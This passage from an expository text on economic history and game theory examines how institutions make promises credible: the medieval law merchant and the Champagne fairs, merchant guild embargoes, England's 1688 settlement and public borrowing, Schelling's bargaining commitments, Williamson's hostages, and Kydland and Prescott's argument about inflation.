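Jan's future trade is worth 0.67 × 0.9/0.1 = 6.03 to him, and he gains 7 − 1 = 6 by cheating Pietro. An award of 3 just covers the cost of Pietro's appeal, but Jan must pay 6 because half is lost before it reaches Pietro. The system holds if Jan's future trade is worth at least as much as this payment, and the payment is at least as large as his gain from cheating. Here 6.03 ≥ 6 ≥ 6, so the condition is barely met. The article's table of examples lists the judgment as 6, but the arithmetic works only if 6 is what it costs Jan. An award of 6 would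 cost him 12, which is more than his future trade is worth, so he would never pay it.

Pietro spends 3 on the appeal and recovers 3, so he gets back none of what he lost in the trade. His loss, β, does not appear in the condition. To deter fraud, the award has to be large enough to make him report it, but it does not have to compensate him.

If the price of a query rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and nothing else changes, Jan's future trade is worth only 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so he would rather leave than pay a judgment that costs him 6. Pietro foresees this and doesn't appeal. Jan's record stays clean, so he can cheat Pietro and keep trading. The judge cannot fix this by awarding less. With an award of 2.7, Jan would pay 5.4, but he would still gain by cheating, and Pietro would lose money by suing.

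A more expensive appeal has the same effect. If C rises to 3.5, the award must be at least 3.5, which costs Jan 7, and he again refuses. When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody appeals or pays a judgment. Merchants pay only Q, but the size of C can still determine whether they are honest.

The inequality G ≤ p × (L + F) shows how the court and reputation work together. When Jan decides whether to cheat, G is 6, and p is 1 because Pietro always appeals and the judge always finds the truth. L is zero because Jan keeps his place in the market if he pays the fine, so only the fine, F = 6, deters him from cheating. When he decides whether to pay, he would gain 6 by refusing but lose trade worth L = 6.03, so he pays. Traders thus pay fines to protect their reputations, and the fines give victims a reason to supply the information on which reputation depends.

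Merchants need little of that information. They only have to know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment today, not whom he has dealt with or whether he once cheated somebody and made amends. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, contrasted this with blockchains such as Bitcoin's, which record every transaction ever made. He thought this was far more information than is needed to keep traders honest.

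### Who judged at Champagne

Milgrom and colleagues took their inspiration partly from the fairs of Champagne, a county east of Paris that its counts ruled almost independently of the French king. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns, and for much of the thirteenth century they were the centre of European trade. Milgrom and colleagues argued that the fairs controlled who came in, so a merchant could assume that anyone he met inside had paid any judgments against him and did not have to make a query before each deal.

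In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) argued that this gets the fairs wrong. They found no private judges. The counts appointed the "fair-wardens" who heard merchants' disputes, and by the 1260s these officials could fine people, jail them and confiscate their goods. The counts also ran four levels of ordinary courts. Local religious houses and three of the towns had their own courts too. The priory of St Ayoul in Provins had jurisdiction for only one week a year, and it was so busy that it usually sat until midnight on the last day. Foreign merchants could choose among these courts, which competed for their fees.

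This evidence is strong on the main point in dispute, which is whether the merchants had state enforcement of contracts. Milgrom and colleagues wrote that medieval merchants developed their own law and courts without it, but merchants at Champagne plainly had it. The evidence is less clear on how much of the merchants' honesty was due to the courts. Edwards and Ogilvie acknowledge that very little is known about how the courts worked, and they think informal pressure was very likely present.

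Their account also needs something like the model's left-hand side. The counts' officials could arrest a debtor in Troyes but not one who had gone home to Genoa. From about 1260 the wardens could respond by banning merchants from the fairs, but Edwards and Ogilvie found no sign that the wardens used such bans to enforce ordinary contracts in the previous eighty years, when the fairs were already flourishing. They suggest that debtors paid because the only way to escape the courts was to stay away from the fairs for good and lose the best market in Europe. Jan makes the same calculation when he decides whether to pay a judgment. But in the model, Jan would lose trade because other merchants check his record and refuse to deal with him, whereas a debtor at Champagne stayed away for fear of arrest, without anyone having to check his record.

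The later bans came closer to justice without police. If a debtor had left Champagne, the wardens wrote to the authorities where he was living and asked them to make him pay or send him back. After at least three letters, they could threaten to exclude that place's merchants from the fairs. Greif interpreted such bans as part of a system in which whole communities of merchants answered for each other's debts. Edwards and Ogilvie disagree, citing a case from 1299–1300 in which the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres. When the mayor decided there was no debt, the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London, whose court had refused to help, rather than those of Florence, the debtor's own city. This is hard to fit to Greif's account, though a single case can't settle how the system generally worked.

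These threats only sometimes worked. London's authorities put the wardens off for seven years, Florence's once replied that they were too busy, and merchants from Cahors traded at the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. The Cahors case also casts some doubt on the idea that everyone inside a fair was in good standing. But creditors kept paying the wardens to send their letters, so they must have expected some chance of success.

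The model requires a judge who has no power over the defendant, and the wardens were in that position when they wrote to London. They were not private judges, but Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the judge might be a local official or a lord's appointee. Edwards and Ogilvie therefore refute the claim that merchants at Champagne managed without public courts, but they do not refute the model's explanation of how a court can collect from someone beyond its power.

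Without the Champagne fairs, the model has no well-documented example of a court that relied on its records alone. The article's other examples don't provide one either. The pillory in New England and the "hue and cry" in medieval England publicized who had done wrong, but the authorities there could also use force. The model shows that a court without police could work under certain conditions, but nobody has shown that long-distance trade ever depended on one.

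### A law of the merchants' own

The wider story about merchant law has weaker support. Milgrom and colleagues relied on the economist Bruce Benson for their claim that a single body of law governed most European commerce by the end of the eleventh century. Benson (2010) later made a stronger claim, describing a customary law that merchants themselves produced, judged and enforced, and that covered virtually all commercial transactions in Europe and the Middle East.

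Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, separates three claims in the law merchant story: that the law was the same everywhere, that it was independent of other legal systems, and that it grew out of custom. Most historians who have searched the archives reject the story. The Latin term *lex mercatoria* appears in medieval England but not on the Continent, and the English sources nearly always use it for special procedures, such as faster hearings, rather than for rules about what merchants owed one another. Emily Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015), argued that merchants had little need for a law of their own because local governments protected their rights. Sachs (2012), in *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair*, found that merchants at English fairs often sued in local courts that heard all kinds of cases and kept to traditional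 methods of proof.

The dispute has lasted for over a century partly because the story is still useful to advocates of corporate self-regulation. Stephen Sachs's *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006) describes how they have cited the medieval merchants as a precedent in urging global companies to write their own law in place of conflicting national laws, but the historians' findings remove that precedent.

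They weaken Theorem 3 less, because it requires only that the judge can recognize cheating, and the rules could differ from one fair to the next. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledged a different weakness. Their model describes a single market, but a real merchant might cheat in one place and keep trading in another where nobody had heard of it. If Jan did half his business beyond the reach of the judge's records, an unpaid judgment would cost him only about 3 in lost trade, and he would not pay 6 to avoid it. A universal merchant law would not have solved this problem unless the courts that applied it also shared their records.

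### The judge who takes bribes

So far the judge has been honest, but his power to report unpaid judgments also lets him invent them. Suppose he threatens to give Jan, who has done nothing wrong, a bad record unless Jan pays a bribe. Theorem 4 shows that Jan may have good reason to refuse, even if he can't warn anyone else.

If Jan refuses, he sits out this trade and earns nothing, then returns to normal business. If he pays, he marks himself as someone who pays. The judge will demand a bribe at every later trade, large enough to take everything Jan could gain from it. Jan then has no future worth protecting, so the best he can do after paying is to cheat his current partner and ignore the judgment. That earns him α − Q, less the bribe. He will refuse even the smallest bribe if

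α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

The judge can make the same calculation. He expects Jan to refuse, and he loses his share of the query fees if Jan stays away from the trade, so he does not ask. His continuing business with each individual merchant keeps him honest, much as next year's harvest keeps Ann honest with Ben.

This test is stricter than the one in Theorem 3, because Jan now has to give up α − Q rather than α − 1. With the earlier numbers, the left-hand side is 6.67 and the right-hand side is still 6.03, so Jan would pay any bribe below 0.64. All three sets of sample numbers in the article satisfy the condition for honest trade but fail this one. In the earlier example, a small increase in δ, from 0.90 to 0.91, is enough to make Jan refuse, because it raises the right-hand side to 6.77.

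Milgrom and colleagues expected bribery by guilty traders to be a bigger problem than extortion by the judge. Extortion hurts the merchant who pays, so he has a reason to resist. But a merchant who has an unpaid judgment gains if the judge hides it. He can cheat an unsuspecting partner, ignore the new judgment as well, and split the gain, α − Q, with the judge. In the example this gain is 6.67, while an honest judge can earn at most 0.66 from the two queries before each trade. Milgrom and colleagues said that preventing such bribery might require further institutions, which they did not model. An auditor who takes fees from the company it audits faces a similar temptation.

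Guha (2012), in *Who Will Monitor the Monitors?*, proposed a way to prevent judges from taking bribes. In her model, merchants belong to guilds and can move to a rival fair. If a guild catches the fair's authorities taking bribes, it can organize all its members to leave, which makes the fair less attractive to the remaining merchants. A judge who takes a bribe therefore risks losing far more than one customer's fees. This only works if somebody discovers the bribe, which is hard when everyone who knows about it has profited.

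The main threat to merchants at the Champagne fairs came from the ruler. The counts earned a great deal from the fairs, so they had good reason to keep merchants coming. In 1285 the county passed to King Philip IV of France, who wanted money for his wars. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, his officials arrested the Italian merchants in 1291 and released them only when they agreed to pay large sums. As the model would predict, the crown made them pay again in 1292, 1295, 1297, 1303 and 1311. In January 1297, as France went to war with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the king's benefit.

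Yearly tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 around 1310. New taxes may have inflated the 1296 figure, but the fairs had yielded about 5,800 around 1275, so the fall was real. John Munro, in *The 'New Institutional Economics' and the Changing Fortunes of Fairs* (2000), blames the spread of warfare from the 1290s, which made it too costly to carry cheap cloth overland. Edwards and Ogilvie agree that war made the decline permanent but think Philip's treatment of the merchants began it. The two causes are hard to separate, since the king was taking the merchants' money to pay for his wars.

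A merchant in the model can refuse to pay by skipping a single trade, but the Italians in 1291 did not have that option because they were already in the king's custody.

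## Binding a ruler: merchant embargoes and the English settlement of 1688

Philip IV could rob the Italian merchants at the Champagne fairs because he commanded the officials whose job was to protect them. Any ruler strong enough to make debtors pay is also strong enough to take the creditors' money, and the creditors have no higher court to turn to. They are safe only if he would lose more by robbing them than he would gain. Foreign merchants may be able to deter him by threatening to leave together. A ruler's own subjects usually can't leave, and in seventeenth-century England they set out to control the king instead.

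### When the whole guild leaves

In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that merchant guilds emerged in the late Middle Ages because they let the rulers of trading centres make credible promises of safety to foreign merchants. A guild was an association of merchants, usually from one town, with some power over its members.

Suppose that a hundred foreign merchants visit a port each year, and that n merchants bring its ruler a yearly revenue of 4n − 0.02n². The first few add almost 4 each, but the hundredth adds almost nothing, because by then the port has nearly all the pepper and cloth it can sell. With all hundred, the ruler earns 200 a year. Each merchant carries goods worth 4 that the ruler could seize. His discount factor is 0.8, so losing 1 every year, starting next year, is as bad for him as losing 4 today.

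If the ruler robs twenty merchants, he gains 80. If only those twenty stay away afterwards, his revenue falls from 200 to 192, a loss worth 32 today, so he robs them. But if all hundred stay away, he loses 800. That is more than the 400 he could get by robbing every merchant in the port, so a threat by all of them to stay away protects each of them.

But an embargo gives merchants a reason to break it. Once the port is empty, the ruler wants the first few merchants back, and they know he would be foolish to rob them. In the example, up to 75 merchants can return safely, because each one's future trade is worth at least as much to him as the goods he could seize. With 75 merchants, he earns 187.5 a year, so the embargo costs him only 50 today. He foresees this, so he robs the twenty merchants for 80.

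Greif and colleagues concluded that a guild had to be able to make its members respect an embargo. A ruler might welcome a guild that could punish him, because without it merchants would expect him to rob some of them and fewer would come.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds could sustain efficient trade without internal discipline, provided they could restrict their membership. But monopolies also restrict who may trade, which makes it harder to tell a guild's purpose from its rules.

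### Protection or monopoly

Dessí and Ogilvie argue in *Social Capital and Collusion* that guilds existed mainly to make monopoly profits. Most guilds were associations of local traders who held privileges from their own ruler, and many of their members never traded abroad. A merchant guild in Paris, for example, mostly supplied the city itself. The merchants of Bruges, the main trading centre of northern Europe, profited from a rule that required foreign merchants to deal through them.

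Dessí and Ogilvie explain these privileges as a method of taxation. A ruler who wanted to tax local trade did not know how much the merchants earned. Tax collectors with local knowledge could keep much of the money for themselves, and they were usually too poor to pay the ruler in advance for the right to collect it. A guild could pool its members' money and pay him a fixed sum. In return, he gave it the right to exclude outsiders from trade. The ruler and the guild both profited at the expense of outsiders and customers.

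This explains local guilds well, but it does not refute a theory about merchants who traded abroad. The two purposes can even support each other, since a merchant who earns monopoly profits as a guild member has more to lose by expulsion and so is easier to hold to an embargo.

Dessí and Ogilvie's evidence about the trading centres is more damaging. Most foreign guilds operated in the same place as half a dozen others, and these guilds fought one another for privileges, sometimes violently. If a ruler robbed one guild's members, its rivals had reason to take over the business rather than join a boycott, and the guild could not have stopped them even if it disciplined its own members perfectly.

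Rulers seem to have cheated people they could replace. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) cites the economic historian John Veitch, who found that medieval states mostly honoured their debts but repudiated them when a second, richer source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a wealthy religious order, in similar circumstances.

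### How the Stuarts borrowed

North and the political scientist Barry Weingast wrote their article to explain how England solved this problem at home. When the Stuart family came to the English throne in 1603, people expected a king to pay for government largely out of his own estates and customary dues. These did not bring in enough, so the kings sold the estates, and each sale reduced their later income. Parliament could grant taxes, but it demanded limits on royal power in return, and the kings refused.

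The early Stuart kings borrowed under threat. Of about £116,000 that James I borrowed in 1611–12, £112,000 was still outstanding in 1616. In 1617 he took nearly £100,000 from lenders in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. In later years he demanded further renewals and paid no interest. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628. In 1626 the government imprisoned leading people who refused to lend, or conscripted them for service abroad.

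The kings broke other promises too. James sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The Crown sold monopolies over established trades such as soap and starch, which ruined people who had already invested in them. In 1640 it seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety. Courts offered little protection, because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him, and a royal court called the Star Chamber made the final ruling in many disputes about his powers.

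In the inequality G ≤ p × (L + F), the probability of detection p was 1, because everybody knew when the king defaulted. But G was large because he was desperate for cash, and L was small because his credit was already so poor that he had little future borrowing to lose. No independent court could impose a penalty F.

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and its supporters went on to defeat and execute Charles I. The conflict resumed after the monarchy returned in 1660. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt, in the Stop of the Exchequer. The Crown then issued new charters to many towns to control whom they sent to Parliament. Of the 104 members these towns elected in the mid-1680s, only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep the future James II off the throne. James then turned on his own supporters too, and they joined the Whigs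 to remove him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

### Why default became more expensive

Parliament gave the throne to James's daughter Mary and her Dutch husband William. North and Weingast argue that the new arrangements made it much harder for the Crown to break its word and gave it less reason to do so.

Parliament re-established its sole right to raise new taxes and limited the money the king could collect independently. In exchange, it voted William enough revenue to fight a major war against France. A king with an adequate income has less to gain by seizing his subjects' bullion. Parliament could also now audit his spending, and it earmarked particular taxes for the interest on each new long-term loan, so he could no longer decide each year whether to pay.

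Judges now kept their posts as long as they behaved well, and the king could not dismiss them for ruling against him. North and Weingast thought this gave the government a way to bind itself, since independent courts could hold it to its agreements. They also thought future kings would be deterred by the fates of Charles I and James II, who had lost their thrones for abusing their power.

The Bank of England added a private safeguard. In 1694, when the government wanted to borrow £1.2 million, it invited the lenders to form the Bank, a company that would also manage its loan accounts. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. According to the historian Macaulay, whom North and Weingast quote, the Bank would have had to stop payment at once if the government had stopped paying interest on its debt. A default on old loans would therefore have cut off new ones while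 the government was still trying to spend them. An immediate penalty is especially useful against a king at war, who cares little about losses in later years.

It is less obvious why Parliament would not rob people itself. North and Weingast argue that the settlement created several veto players, people or bodies whose consent is needed to change a policy. The Crown had to propose any spending, the Commons had to grant it and the Lords had to assent, while the courts protected private rights. Parliament also represented the wealthy people who stood to lose from confiscation or default. In Shepsle's terms, the commitment was mainly imperative for the king, who could not act alone, and motivational for Parliament, which had no wish to act against its own supporters.

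North and Weingast's main evidence is how much the government could borrow:

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1710 | 9.8 | 21.4 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

Government debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national product to about 40 percent in the first nine years after the settlement, yet interest rates fell. The government paid 14 percent on a long-term loan in January 1693, 8 percent on the loan that founded the Bank of England, and 6.3 percent on a loan in 1697. The rate was back at 8 percent in 1698, but had fallen to 5 percent by 1721 and 3 percent by 1731. Since the government was borrowing far more at lower rates, lenders must have become more willing to lend. North and Weingast infer that they had come to trust the government.

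The rise in lending is hard to dismiss, even though the early figures are rough. The fall in interest rates is weaker evidence because the series of long-term rates begins five years after the revolution. For earlier years, North and Weingast could report only that the Crown paid between 6 and 30 percent on small, short-term loans.

### Interest rates that stayed high

The economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh disputed this part of the argument in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006). According to Cox's *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), they found that England did not match the best continental borrowers until 1730, some forty years after the revolution. They concluded that financial markets do not reward countries for better institutions in the short run. The economic historian Stephan Epstein noted that in the early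 1690s the English Crown was still paying 10 percent on short-term loans, while the Dutch Republic paid less than 4 percent on long-term loans and France, an absolute monarchy, paid 5 percent. He thought English rates fell because England belatedly copied continental methods of managing debt.

One reply is that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. A lender who fears default can ask for a higher rate, but this also increases what the borrower would gain by defaulting, so it is safer to lend less or for a shorter time. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, argue that lenders had rationed credit to the Stuarts in this way. If so, greater trust should mainly have increased how much the government could borrow, and the debt figures show that increase.

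The credit-rationing reply is persuasive about the years before 1688, when the Crown had no voluntary long-term loans and therefore no long-term rate to compare with later ones. Cox adds that Sussman and Yafeh's own figures show the cost of long-term debt falling from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699. Lenders may have charged extra at first because the borrower was unfamiliar, then lowered their rates. He also argues, against Epstein, that continental monarchs could support long-term debt because they controlled their own taxes. An English king didn't control his, so his poor credit was a political problem rather than a technical one.

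But lenders may have lent more simply because they saw that the government could now afford to repay them, whether or not they trusted the constitution. Tax receipts had averaged about £1.5 million a year between 1665 and 1685, and they more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. Cox answers that the higher taxes also resulted from the settlement, because Parliament would not have granted so much money to a king it could not control.

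The evidence for North and Weingast's claim about private property is weaker. The economic historian Gregory Clark examined returns on land, houses and other assets that charities owned between 1540 and 1837. Returns should have fallen after 1688 if owners had stopped fearing confiscation, but he found no fall. Cox replies that kings had little interest in robbing charities. He thinks the revolution mattered for property that depended on the government's permission, such as the right to build a toll road, because the king could no longer undercut one investor by selling a rival charter to another. Dan Bogart's figures fit this narrower claim. Investors completed about as much work on roads and rivers between 1695 and 1709 as they had between 1604 and 1688. Pincus and Robinson agree with the critics that ordinary property was already reasonably safe under the Stuarts.

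### Who holds the veto

A veto over default protects lenders only if the people who hold it want the lenders repaid. The political scientist David Stasavage raised this objection in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003). Many government creditors supported the Whigs, while the rival Tories drew much of their support from landowners, who paid heavy taxes to service the debt. He argues that Parliament's new powers were not enough to reassure lenders, and that borrowing became reliably cheap only once the Whigs gained lasting control of government after 1715.

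The timing of North and Weingast's figures fits this account, since the government still paid 6.25 percent interest in 1707 and reached 3 percent only in 1731. But the return of peace and lenders' growing experience with the new system could also explain that timing. Changes in party control provide better evidence. In 1696 Tory leaders tried to destroy the Bank of England and replace it with a bank of their own. Pincus and Robinson, drawing on Stasavage, report that Whig financiers refused to lend to the Tory government that took office in 1710, which set off an international financial crisis. Lenders should not have cared so much who won an election if only the number of veto players mattered.

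Pincus and Robinson accept that 1688 was a turning point, but deny that new written rules made it one. Parliament had audited royal spending in the 1640s and again from 1667, and had already outlawed courts like the Star Chamber. Kings had known since the execution of Charles I that they could lose their thrones, but this did not restrain James II. Government was also no more predictable after 1688, with several failed rebellions and a civil war in 1715.

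The change, in their view, was in who held power. Trade had enriched merchants, manufacturers and townspeople, many of whom were Whigs. William sympathized with the Tories on most issues, but his priority was the war against Louis XIV of France, and only the Whigs were willing to pay for the huge land campaign he wanted. So he gave up things that James had kept. For example, he let Parliament abolish a hearth tax that had brought James £200,000 a year, and he did nothing when a judge ruled that the king could not create overseas trading monopolies by himself. Parliament's sessions grew to an average of 112 days, almost twice as long as before, and it passed more than twice as many laws.

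Unlike North and Weingast's article, this explains why old rules began to work. But Pincus and Robinson do not show exactly what stopped a later king from taking the powers back, and they say the question needs much more research.

### A king on a short leash

Cox disagrees that the written and customary rules changed so little. He thinks North and Weingast, like their critics, overlooked the most important reforms. He argues that the Stuarts had been trying to escape Parliament's control rather than to plunder their subjects in general, so the promises that mattered were the ones kings made to Parliament.

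His first reform is the use of time limits on taxes. James II received the main customs duties for life. William received them for six months, then for another six months, then for one year, four years and five years. Cox measures the force of the threat to let a tax lapse with the formula

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ/(P + T),

where T is the yearly revenue that Parliament can end in n years, P is the king's permanent revenue and r is the rate at which he discounts the future. William had about £2.9 million a year, of which roughly £2.2 million could lapse. With r at 10 percent and n at one year, the threat was worth 69 percent of his income. For James, it was worth only 7 percent. William could not take the money and ignore Parliament for a decade, because he would need its agreement again within months. The time limits gave the two sides the kind of frequent dealings that Ann and Ben have at harvest.

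The second reform gave Parliament control over new borrowing. The House of Commons had tried in 1682 to stop people from lending to the king without its approval, and William accepted this principle in 1693, when he was short of money for the war. Cox estimates that the annual loans Parliament authorized equaled about 5 percent of royal income under the last two Stuart kings before the revolution and 75 percent in the first years after it. The share was still 46 percent in 1699–1700, when England was at peace, so the war cannot explain the whole change.

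Cox rejects North and Weingast's view that Parliament had a veto over default. If an earmarked tax did not raise enough to pay the lenders, the government needed a new law to find the rest, and either the king or Parliament could cause a default by refusing consent. Veto players therefore make a promise more credible when keeping it requires no change, as with a promise not to alter the terms of a loan. When keeping a promise requires a new decision, adding veto players makes it harder to keep, because each of them can block that decision.

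In 1698 the government partly solved this problem by setting up a separate fund to cover shortfalls in the taxes earmarked for particular loans. Lenders no longer depended on the yield of a single tax, and fewer shortfalls would require a new political bargain.

The third reform Cox describes made ministers answerable to Parliament for what the king did. Cox thinks the threat to depose a king had little effect on everyday policy because it was so dangerous to carry out. Cutting off the king's money was also risky if he had an army in the field. Making him dismiss a minister was much easier, and Parliament could use its control of taxes to insist on it. Like the small first fines Ostrom found in villages, this penalty was useful because people were willing to impose it.

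Cox's figures are the best evidence that rules mattered in their own right, because they show a large and sudden change in what Parliament could withhold. They do not explain why William accepted the change, and Pincus and Robinson's account of the war and the Whigs is stronger on that point. The time limits worked because William needed money that only Parliament would supply, and he had reason to meet the Whigs' demands because they were willing to supply it.

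### North's later doubt

North and Weingast had conceded that England might eventually have restrained its kings without the revolution, because its common law and property rights were already strong. North later doubted that such a constitution is sufficient by itself, and England's history gives that doubt some support. Parliament passed a law requiring annual parliaments in the reign of Edward III, but it has met every year only since 1689, more than three centuries later.

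## Hostages, irreversible steps and delegated authority

William III let Parliament limit him because he needed its money. A party may also choose to limit itself if it gains enough from having its promise believed. It can take a step it cannot undo, hand over something it will lose if it cheats, or give the decision to someone else.

### The buyer who cannot pay more

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that a bargainer can become stronger by losing options. He imagined a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so he won't believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. The buyer can make it his limit by signing an enforceable contract to pay a third person $5,000 if he ever gives more than $16,000 for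 the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

A forfeit of only $3,000 would be too small, because the buyer would still be willing to pay up to $17,000 and the seller could hold out for that.

The seller must also learn of the bet before he commits himself. If he never hears of it, he will keep asking for $19,000, and the buyer will have restricted his own offer for nothing. If the seller has already made a similar bet against accepting less than $19,000, neither can give way, and they lose a sale that both wanted. Schelling thought this danger was greatest when people bargain by letter, because each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives.

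Threats work in the same way. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop forces the other driver to yield, if the other driver sees this in time. *Credible commitments* gives the military example of American troops in Cold War Europe. Many Europeans doubted that the United States would fight a general war for their sake. But a Soviet invasion would first have had to kill thousands of American soldiers, and the United States would then have found it very hard to stay out.

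A step meant to be irreversible fails as a commitment if someone finds a way to reverse it. The person who holds the bet will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so they may agree to release the buyer if the seller pays them a few hundred dollars. The buyer can then afford to pay $19,000 again. A buyer who foresees this will bet with someone the seller can't easily reach, or with many people at once.

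A promise differs from these tactics because it binds the promisor to the other party, who can release the promisor from it. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, which he used to illustrate his approach. The house example is simpler than a confrontation between governments, since both men know exactly what the bet costs and whom it binds. Schelling himself wrote that most real ways of committing oneself are ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available. His logic shows what a successful commitment requires, but it can't show how often governments manage to make one.

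### How large a bond

Few people can make cheating impossible for themselves, but many can make it expensive. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, treated this as the modern use of hostages. The inequality G ≤ p × (L + F) gives the size of the bond if one solves it for F:

F ≥ G/p − L.

Suppose a supplier can gain 100 by secretly using cheap materials, and its future business with the customer is worth 150. The bond it needs depends heavily on the chance that the customer will catch it:

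| Chance of detection | Smallest bond that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | none |
| 1 in 2 | 50 |
| 1 in 4 | 250 |
| 1 in 10 | 850 |

A supplier may not have 850 to pledge, or may find it too costly to tie up so much money. Better inspection is then the only way to make the promise believable.

Mistaken accusations raise the cost further. Suppose the customer catches a cheat one time in four but also wrongly accuses an honest supplier one time in twenty. Cheating now raises the chance of punishment by only 0.20, from 0.05 to 0.25, so the bond has to rise from 250 to 350. An honest supplier expects to lose 0.05 × (150 + 350) = 25 to wrongful accusations, and it will refuse the contract if the business earns it less than that.

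The hostage can be an investment rather than a sum of money. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, discussed franchise chains, where travellers choose a branch because they trust the chain's name. A branch that lowers its quality keeps the savings, but the damage to the name hurts all the branches. So the chain may require the branch's owner to rent the site from it on a short lease. If the chain ends the contract, the owner has to leave and loses any investment in the site that he cannot take with him. Williamson argued that the owners might well demand such a rule themselves, since each suffers when another branch cheats.

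Williamson's formal model explains why a buyer might offer a hostage without any pressure. The buyer orders a part before knowing what it will be worth to him, which could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. A supplier can make it for 60 with ordinary equipment, and can put everything to another use if the buyer cancels. Or it can spend 15 in advance on a special machine with no other use, and then make the part for 20. Competition keeps prices at the level where suppliers just break even. With these illustrative numbers, the model gives:

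| Arrangement | Price | Buyer takes the part if it is worth more than | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equipment | 60 | 60 | 8 |
| Special machine, no hostage | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Special machine, buyer forfeits 15 if he cancels | 35 | 20 | 17 |

Without a hostage, the supplier has to recover the cost of the machine from the half of orders that go ahead, so it charges 50. The buyer cancels when the part is worth 40 to him, although it would cost only 20 to make. With a hostage of 15, the supplier recovers the cost of the machine whether or not the buyer cancels, so it can charge 35. The buyer now takes the part whenever it is worth more than the 20 it costs to make, because he would lose the hostage by cancelling. He gains 4.5 by offering the hostage.

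### The ugly princess

The supplier in the last row earns 15 over its running costs if the sale goes ahead and receives 15 if the buyer cancels. A dishonest supplier can do better by only pretending to buy the machine and then provoking the buyer to cancel. It might hold back information the buyer needs, or meet the literal terms of the contract while cooperating as little as possible. Williamson thought a court would find this hard to detect or prove.

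His answer was that a king who must give up one of two daughters he loves equally should offer the ugly one. He would fear losing either daughter just as much, so both would bind him equally well, but his enemy has less reason to keep the ugly one. Parisi (2017) uses this example to distinguish a hostage from collateral, which both parties usually value about equally.

The same applies to the supplier who needed a bond of 250. Suppose the customer would lose future trade worth 150 if he seized the bond on a false charge. He would still gain by seizing 250 in cash, but he would lose by seizing the supplier's specialised tools if they were worth 250 to the supplier and only 20 to him.

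An ugly hostage, which is worth little to its holder, compensates a victim less well. In Williamson's model, the supplier can charge 35 only because the forfeited 15 makes up for its useless machine. If the buyer pledged something worth 15 to him but only 5 to the supplier, the supplier would have to charge about 38. An ugly hostage therefore works best when the aim is to deter cheating and the holder might be dishonest. If the aim is also to cover a loss, money is better, preferably held by a third party with some reason to be honest.

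The holder of an ugly hostage may also have no reason to carry out the threat. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives the example of King Stephen of England, who held the son of the nobleman John Marshal. John broke his word and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued the hostage, but the boy lived because Stephen could not bring himself to kill a child.

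### Why a well-meaning government inflates

Kydland and Prescott used inflation to show why a government might do better without the power to choose. In their model, unemployment is at its natural rate when people predict inflation correctly, and falls below that rate only when inflation is higher than they expected. One reason is that firms and workers often fix wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to prices and firms hire more.

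Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government wants unemployment 4 points below the natural rate. Its annual loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between unemployment and that target.

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the first percentage point of inflation does little harm and cuts unemployment, so the government breaks the promise. People foresee this and expect 4 percent inflation, the rate at which the government no longer wants to add more. Because nobody is surprised, the country gets inflation without any fall in unemployment, which stays at its natural rate.

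Kydland and Prescott proposed a fixed rule, simple enough for everyone to notice when a policymaker departs from it. Congress might pass monetary policy rules that took effect only after two years, by which time people would have adjusted to them. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested delegation instead. As Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) summarise it in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, the government should hand policy to a "conservative" central banker who cares more about stable prices, relative to output, than society does.

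The choice between a rule and a banker depends on how much the economy changes after people have formed their expectations. Suppose a shock then raises or lowers unemployment by 2 points, with equal probability, and the banker puts four times as much weight on inflation as the government does. The results are:

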